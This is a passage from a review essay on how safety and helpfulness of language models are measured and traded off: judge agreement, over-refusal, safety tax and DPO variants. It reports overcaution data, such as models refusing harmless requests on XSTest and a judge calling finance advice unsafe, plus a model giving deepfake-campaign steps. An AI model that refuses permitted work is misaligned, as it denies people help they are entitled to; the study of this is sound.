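Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Correcting for chance matters when most answers get the same label. If two judges each randomly label 95 per cent of answers safe, they will agree 90.5 per cent of the time. An observed agreement of 92 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.16.

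Agreement also depends on the type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge answers from GPT-4o-mini, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa. For English prompts about violence and other obvious harms, alpha was 0.90 for refusal and 0.60 for safety. For prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha for safety was −0.04, even though the judges gave the same label 74 per cent of the time. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that such advice was inappropriate from a language model.

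A judge's instructions can matter more than the model it uses. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges on about 563,000 answers and found an overall kappa of only 0.23. Two of the judges used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, yet their kappa was 0.03. One followed StrongREJECT, which scores how far an answer complies with a harmful request, while the other classified answers for safety. To keep only the answers on which the judges largely agreed, Jeon and colleagues had to discard about 45 per cent of the data.

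On a separate test set, Llama Guard 4 marked 3.5 per cent of answers harmful, while the Claude safety judge marked 25.1 per cent. Jeon and colleagues also report error rates for each judge, but these are less reliable because the "correct" labels describe the prompts rather than the answers, so a good refusal of a harmful prompt would count as harmful.

Safety classifiers can flag similar shares of answers but disagree about which ones to flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged 14, 17 and 20 per cent of answers. Pairwise kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.47 to 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. The choice of classifier could therefore change which of two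 models looks safer, depending on the mix of prompts.

#### Comparisons with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, matched human labels only slightly more often than a coin flip would, on average. The study collected 6,642 labels for answers that four open models gave to harmful prompts, mostly under deliberate attack. People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. An attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice.

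That result doesn't mean that half of all published safety labels are wrong. Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels only for answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. A judge would do much better on a complete set of answers. Even so, people considered 78 per cent of the flagged answers harmless. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, but its counts are clear.)

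Some attacks generate many answers and count as successful if a judge flags any of them as harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers. After 100 attempts, the chance of a false success is about 10 per cent, and after 10,000 attempts it is almost certain. Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. If the reported rate is 40 per cent and people confirm half of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 20 per cent. The correction does not account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

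Judges can also be too lenient. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions with a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section.

Other comparisons with people are more encouraging. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests safety in African languages, human reviewers agreed with more than 87 per cent of a judge's labels. This raw percentage is not corrected for chance agreement, and the reviewers were checking existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found high agreement between judges and people on whether an answer was a refusal, but less on its relevance and psychological grounding, where the language model gave higher scores than people did.

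Pasch found that language-model judges rated ethical refusals generously, but not refusals for technical reasons. These judges may therefore count refusals fairly reliably but still overrate their quality.

### Why a combined score is arbitrary

Some comparisons need a single winner, and the simplest way to get one is to average safety and helpfulness. But the weights then express a judgement about how much one goal is worth in terms of the other. Kim and colleagues' human results show how much the choice can matter:

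| Model | 25% safety, 75% helpfulness | Equal weights | 75% safety, 25% helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 75.9 | 64.9 | 54.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 60.6 | 71.5 | 82.3 |
| SafeDPO | 61.0 | 72.1 | 83.2 |

SafeDPO scores higher than the fine-tuned model only if safety has more than about 42 per cent of the weight. Equal weighting is itself a judgement that one percentage point of safety is worth one point of helpfulness. It also gives a score of 50 both to a model that refuses everything, with 100 per cent for safety and zero for helpfulness, and to a model that scores 50 per cent on each.

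When the helpfulness measure is a win rate, the ranking can depend on the comparison model, even with fixed weights. Suppose model A has a harmless ratio of 95 per cent and a win rate of 40 per cent, while model B has 85 and 52 per cent. With equal weights, B leads by 68.5 to 67.5. If a stronger comparison model is used, with a Bradley–Terry reward 2 higher, the win rates fall to about 8 and 13 per cent, and A leads by about 52 to 49. The gap between the win rates has shrunk from 12 points to less than 5, so the 10-point difference in harmless ratio now decides the ranking.

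### What a sound evaluation reports

A sound evaluation would report safety and helpfulness separately, on different sets of prompts. Kim and colleagues' main test uses one set for both, and Nguyen and colleagues use that same set. A third set, of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, would measure over-refusal. Kim and colleagues include XSTest, which does this, but Nguyen and colleagues have no such test. A sound evaluation would also report average answer length with any helpfulness score, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

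The evaluator should have had no part in training the model, labelling its preference pairs or choosing its settings. A second evaluator from another developer would help reveal over-optimisation, and human labels on a random sample of answers would give an estimate of the judge's errors. That sample needs to include answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged. The report should also print the full instructions for judges and raters, as Kim and colleagues do. Without them, readers could not have explained why GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed.

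Evaluators also need to test each method at several settings. Kim and colleagues' main comparison uses a margin of 10 for SafeDPO and none for ordinary DPO. Adding the same margin to DPO trained on the harmlessness ranking closes most of the gap in harmless ratio, so the comparison overstates how much of SafeDPO's advantage comes from its data rules. Plotting safety against helpfulness across settings gives a curve for each method. If one method's curve shows greater helpfulness at every level of safety, that method is better on those measures, however a developer weighs them. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much safety the developer requires.

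## How large the trade-off is, and whether it can be avoided

When people say that safety training makes a model less helpful, they may mean that the model gives less help with harmful requests, gives less help with harmless ones, or gets worse at tasks like mathematics. The evidence for these three claims is very different, and a single helpfulness score on mixed prompts can't separate them.

### Harmful prompts

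On harmful prompts, part of the drop in helpfulness follows from how helpfulness is defined. If the definition leaves out safety, as it did for Kim and colleagues' human raters, every proper refusal lowers the model's helpfulness score.

Researchers can also make the trade-off unavoidable through their choice of data. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) tests a method for choosing between two existing answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper uses only pairs where the answers differ in severity of harm and the more helpful one is not the safer one. Choosing the more helpful answer therefore always adds harm, so no method can score perfectly on both goals.

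Even where the conflict between safety and helpfulness is unavoidable, a good method can do better than a random choice, because some pairs of answers involve more harm than others. Suppose the more helpful answer is one level more severe than the safer one on one prompt and three levels more severe on another. Taking the safer answer only on the second prompt gives the more helpful answer half the time, with an average excess severity of 0.5. Tossing a coin on both prompts gives the more helpful answer just as often, but with an average excess of 1.0.

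### Harmless prompts

A model could in principle answer every harmless prompt and still refuse every harmful one. In practice, the loss of helpfulness on harmless prompts ranges from almost nothing to a lot. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Half of the conversations were ordinary, and in the other half a user worked towards a harmful goal over several messages. The safety column below shows the average of five tests of such attacks. XSB, like XSTest, measures over-refusal, and MT-Bench scores the quality of conversation from 1 to 10.

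| Model | Safe answers (%) | Refused on XSTest (%) | Refused on XSB (%) | MT-Bench | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.20 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after DPO | 69.4 | 10.4 | 34.4 | 6.26 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.08 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after DPO | 80.2 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 5.87 | 64.2 |

Qwen refused 47 more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts after training, and Llama refused one more. Qwen also gained far more safety, but its over-refusal on XSTest still rose more for each point of safety gained, by about 0.55 points, compared with about 0.04 for Llama. The training settings differed between the two models, so the model itself may not be the cause. Conversation quality hardly changed for either model, which suggests that most of the loss in helpfulness was on prompts that look harmful.

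The Arabic models that Zbib and colleagues trained vary just as much when we compare the final DPO models with the models before any of this training. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 69.9 to 89.5 per cent, and its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8.3 to 13.7 per cent. Llama-3-8B gained a little less safety, from 79.6 to 96.2 per cent, but its refusals of harmless prompts tripled from 10.6 to 31.3 per cent. ALLaM improved on both measures, refusing fewer harmless prompts (16.3 per cent, down from 19.4) and more harmful ones (88.1 per cent, up from 86.2). Only the first of these changes is larger than sampling error, so ALLaM became more helpful with no measurable loss of safety.

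### General ability

A loss of general ability after safety training is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning as the drop in a model's score from before that training to after it, with no tax if the score stays the same or rises.

*Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that were trained to reason at length and then given safety training. The reasoning training made them less safe. The safety training restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, though only for this sequence of training stages. It also found that training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain, a dataset whose safe answers include reasoning, but reduced accuracy more. The loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on the kind of safe answer used in training.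 *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

Ordinary DPO seems to reduce general ability less. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, general ability changed by less than a point on either model. However, they measured it without the chat template (the markers that set out a conversation), which they note makes the scores largely insensitive to safety training. Losses were larger in other experiments, such as the comparison with Suan and Tan and colleagues' runs with the most safety data.

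Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report a more direct test in *Olmo 3*, although it used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference optimisation. They added one kind of data at a time to a base mixture and trained the older OLMo 2 model on each version. Adding safety data lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, the lowest of any addition. Most of the fall came from a coding test, which dropped from 23.2 to 14.0, and from IFEval, while knowledge on MMLU rose slightly. But adding instruction-following data also lowered the coding score, to 14.6, so the coding loss may have little to do with safety and may come from coding's smaller share of the mixture.

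### Before and after DPO in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and published their scores after each stage of training. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models reason at length first. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, and MATH is a set of maths problems.

| Model | Stage | Safety | AlpacaEval (%) | MATH | MMLU |
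|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct | Fine-tuning | 92.1 | 42.2 | 74.4 | 79.0 |
| 32B Instruct | DPO | 88.9 | 69.7 | 86.6 | 81.9 |
| 32B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 59.8 | 93.4 | 80.9 |
| 7B Instruct | Fine-tuning | 89.5 | 21.8 | 65.1 | 67.1 |
| 7B Instruct | DPO | 89.9 | 43.3 | 79.6 | 69.1 |
| 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 87.6 | 40.9 | 87.3 | 69.1 |
| 32B Think | Fine-tuning | 64.8 | 69.1 | 95.6 | 85.3 |
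| 32B Think | DPO | 65.3 | 78.6 | 95.9 | 85.2 |
| 32B Think | Reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 74.2 | 96.1 | 85.4 |
| 32B Think | Longer reinforcement learning | 83.6 | 69.1 | 96.2 | 86.4 |

DPO produced at most a small trade-off between safety and helpfulness in the models in the table. It raised the 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points and lowered its safety score by 3.2 points. On the other models, AlpacaEval improved by 10 to 22 points and safety rose by half a point or less.

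These figures reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much helpfulness was lost because of the safety pairs. Only about a tenth of the Instruct models' DPO prompts come from safety datasets. In many of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer, so DPO mostly taught the Instruct models to prefer the stronger Qwen3 model's answers.

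The last two rows are the best evidence here that making a model safer need not reduce its ability. Ettinger and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on the same data, and the safety score rose by 14.8 points while mathematics and knowledge scores held steady or improved. The AlpacaEval score fell by 5 points, however, so the model may have become worse at ordinary conversation.

In an outside audit, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller, 7B models on two sets of harmful prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They found that DPO raised the share of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and the Think models, whereas the developers' own safety scores rose slightly at that stage. On one of the sets, SORRY-Bench, the base model gave 39.0 per cent unsafe answers, and the Instruct model gave 3.0 per cent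 after fine-tuning and 3.9 per cent at the end of training. Nearly all the safety came from fine-tuning, and the later changes are so small that their direction can depend on which test is used.

Latif and colleagues also turned Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off without changing its weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across all four model sizes, and the increase was statistically clear at the three smaller ones. A model's safety can therefore depend on its settings at run time as well as on its training.

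### Agents trained in sequence

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether safety survives later training for helpfulness. The models act as agents, carrying out tasks with simulated tools such as a medical records system. Most of the 144 tasks, from the ToolEmu benchmark, are legitimate but leave out something important. One asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the records, but afterwards it asked the user for the dose.

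An agent that looks up the missing information and then acts can score 3 out of 3 on both safety and helpfulness, so the way they are defined here doesn't force a trade-off.

Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 models, and two judge models scored each attempt for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut built DPO pairs from attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 (14B) on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on safety then helpfulness, on helpfulness then safety, and on the average of the two scores. The judge that hadn't labelled a model's training data scored that model on new tasks. The table averages the published scores over the four models and both judges, for β = 0.05.

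| Training | Helpfulness (0–3) | Safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Plaut measures persistence as the share of the safety gap between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models that remains after the second stage. Here that share is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or 84 per cent, and the average at β = 0.1 was also 84 per cent. Helpfulness persisted much less when safety training came second, with 11 per cent of the helpfulness gap remaining at β = 0.05 and 4 per cent at β = 0.1.

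Across all the configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A straight line accounts for 77 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals together produced only another point on that line, so it did not avoid the trade-off. Some of the correlation probably arises because the helpfulness-only models sit at one end of the line and every model trained on safety data sits towards the other.

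Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but has not ruled it out, and the scores make it hard to dismiss. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness unchanged, with three models gaining about 0.1 points each and Llama losing 0.3. If this training could barely make a model more helpful, the fact that models stayed safe after it is weak evidence about how stronger training would affect safety.

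The tasks themselves do not force this trade-off. GPT-5.1 averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety, making it roughly as safe as the safety-only models and far more helpful. The training data included its attempts, but the smaller models did not learn from DPO to combine the two goals. A shortage of examples may be one reason, since the datasets covering both goals had about 2,100 and 3,600 pairs, while those covering a single goal had between 10,000 and 13,400.

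### Combining two requests in one prompt

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the trade-off to single-purpose prompts, which they argue limit how well any answer can do on both safety and helpfulness. Training on harmful prompts mostly teaches a model to refuse, and training on ordinary ones teaches it to help, but neither teaches it to do both at once.

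They first measured the conflict on a Llama 3 model trained only on example answers. Llama Guard 3 judged the model's answers to harmful prompts from AdvBench. For prompts from AlpacaEval, another judge compared the model's answers with the starting model's.

| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO, safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
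| Both goals, 16 answers per prompt | 99.5 | 54.4 |
| Both goals, 32 answers per prompt | 99.6 | 53.0 |
| Both goals, 64 answers per prompt | 99.4 | 54.3 |

For the last three rows, the model wrote many answers to each prompt. The winner was the safe answer with the highest reward score, and the loser was the unsafe answer with the lowest, or the worst safe answer if none was unsafe. Training on the goals one after the other gave lower win rates, between 34 and 46 per cent. (One average in that table is a misprint. A harmless ratio of 97.88 and a win rate of 34.40 average 66.14, not 63.14.)

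Huang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the prompt itself limits the win rate, since more answers did not raise it. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because drawing more answers from the same model shows more precisely what it tends to write but doesn't change it. Only the best answer improves, and only slowly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3.

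#### How MORA rewrites the prompts

Their method, MORA, starts with harmful prompts for which the model's answers score low on helpfulness. A language model merges each prompt with an unrelated harmless request and writes four versions of the result. In one example, the user asks how to get a neighbour's legally parked car towed and then asks about the thinking errors that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct.

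The model being trained writes eight answers to each version. MORA drops versions where all eight are safe or all eight are unsafe. From the rest, it keeps the version with the widest reward gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as the DPO pair. The best safe answer will usually decline the harmful request and answer the harmless one, so a blanket refusal is no longer the obvious choice for the preferred answer. Huang, Lin and colleagues made 5,856 such pairs and used them in place of the ordinary safety data.

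When MORA was used to train for both safety and helpfulness, with UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data, 96.5 per cent of answers were harmless and the win rate was 79.1 per cent. Ordinary DPO on mixed data produced 56.2 per cent harmless answers and a win rate of 71.1 per cent, while the best rival method reached 94.0 and 70.1 per cent.

#### An escape or a different task?

MORA was tested on ordinary prompts, each with a single purpose, so it did not gain an advantage from being tested on its own kind of prompt. Its win rate was also slightly above the 77.2 per cent that DPO reached on UltraFeedback alone. On these tests, the model became very safe with no visible loss of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

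MORA leaves the conflict on harmful prompts in place. A merged prompt contains two separate requests, so the model can refuse one and answer the other, but no single request becomes both dangerous and worth fulfilling. MORA trains the model to tell the two apart, much as harmless look-alikes do in training against over-refusal. I would therefore count MORA as a way to avoid losing helpfulness on harmless prompts, a loss that was already avoidable in principle.

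MORA's gain is probably smaller than it looks. Its 79 per cent and the earlier 54 per cent were obtained with different helpfulness datasets, and DPO on helpfulness alone already scores 9 points higher with UltraFeedback than with the dataset used before. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training pairs and judged the final answers. The win rates are not controlled for answer length, and in a published example about Thanksgiving turkeys, MORA's answer is several times as long as the original model's. There was no test of over-refusal.

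Some trade-off also remained when Huang, Lin and colleagues trained for safety and helpfulness one after the other. MORA's win rate was 73.2 per cent when safety came first and 64.4 per cent when helpfulness came first, and more than 99 per cent of answers were harmless with either order.

In the same experiment, ordinary DPO gave 90.4 per cent harmless answers after safety training alone, 38.5 per cent after helpfulness training alone, and 56.5 per cent after safety and then helpfulness training. By Plaut's formula, only 35 per cent of the safety gain persisted. The helpfulness training clearly worked here, since it raised the win rate from 50 to 77 per cent. The contrast with Plaut's result is what one would expect if safety survives mainly when the later training is weak, but the tasks are too different to settle the matter.

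### Released models

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) compared released models of up to 70 billion parameters. They translated harmful requests into dozens of languages, then replaced the dangerous details with innocent ones to create matching harmless requests. One judge model scored every answer.

| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
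|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS were equally safe on these prompts, but GPT-OSS refused nine times as many harmless requests. A model can evidently reach that level of safety without a high refusal rate. The exact rates are uncertain because human raters agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. On a second set of prompts, Qwen3.5 refused 17.0 per cent of the harmless requests and GPT-OSS 45.1 per cent.

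These models differ in size, data and every stage of training, so we can't tell from the comparison which loss is better. We can't tell from the system cards that companies publish with new models either. A card may report how often a model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, but we can't attribute those rates to a DPO loss because they also reflect pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any separate filters.

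### Is the trade-off inherent?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause. By contrast, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence on the tax and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss.

Safety training does not always reduce a model's general ability. Longer reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 much safer without hurting its mathematics or knowledge, and one of the loss functions tested on Falcon 11B made that model much safer without lowering its IFEval score. Safety training does reduce general ability in some set-ups, particularly when it follows reasoning training, but the size of the drop varies with the data and the method.

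Models that are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones still face a trade-off, but a much smaller one. Suppose a model estimates how harmful each request is and refuses everything above some threshold, and that its estimates for harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the means are 2 standard deviations apart, the model must refuse 24 per cent of harmless requests to refuse 90 per cent of harmful ones, and 63 per cent to refuse 99 per cent. If the means are 4 standard deviations apart, those shares of harmless requests fall to 0.3 and 5 per cent.

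In this picture, changing a weight or a margin mostly moves the threshold, while better data and labels can move the two distributions apart. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the whole frontier dropped as more of their labels conflicted. It also fits the results for BFPO, which combines the two labels and came close to the safety of safety-only training with a much higher win rate. The starting model matters too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 9.1 points, but by only 6.8 points when the model had seen safety data late in pretraining. With a lower DPO learning rate, over-refusal was about the same for both versions.

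Changing the training algorithm can also help. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) changes how updates for the two goals are combined, and reports better trade-offs between them on 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Extra computation alone may not be enough. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that longer supervised fine-tuning did not improve the balance between safety and refusals, and that the learning rate affected this balance more.

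Better data can't remove the trade-off entirely, because some requests are ambiguous. A worried parent and someone planning harm could use the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the model sees only those words, it has to treat both people alike. A partial answer can reduce the trade-off, but it may still withhold some information from the parent and give some to the person planning harm.
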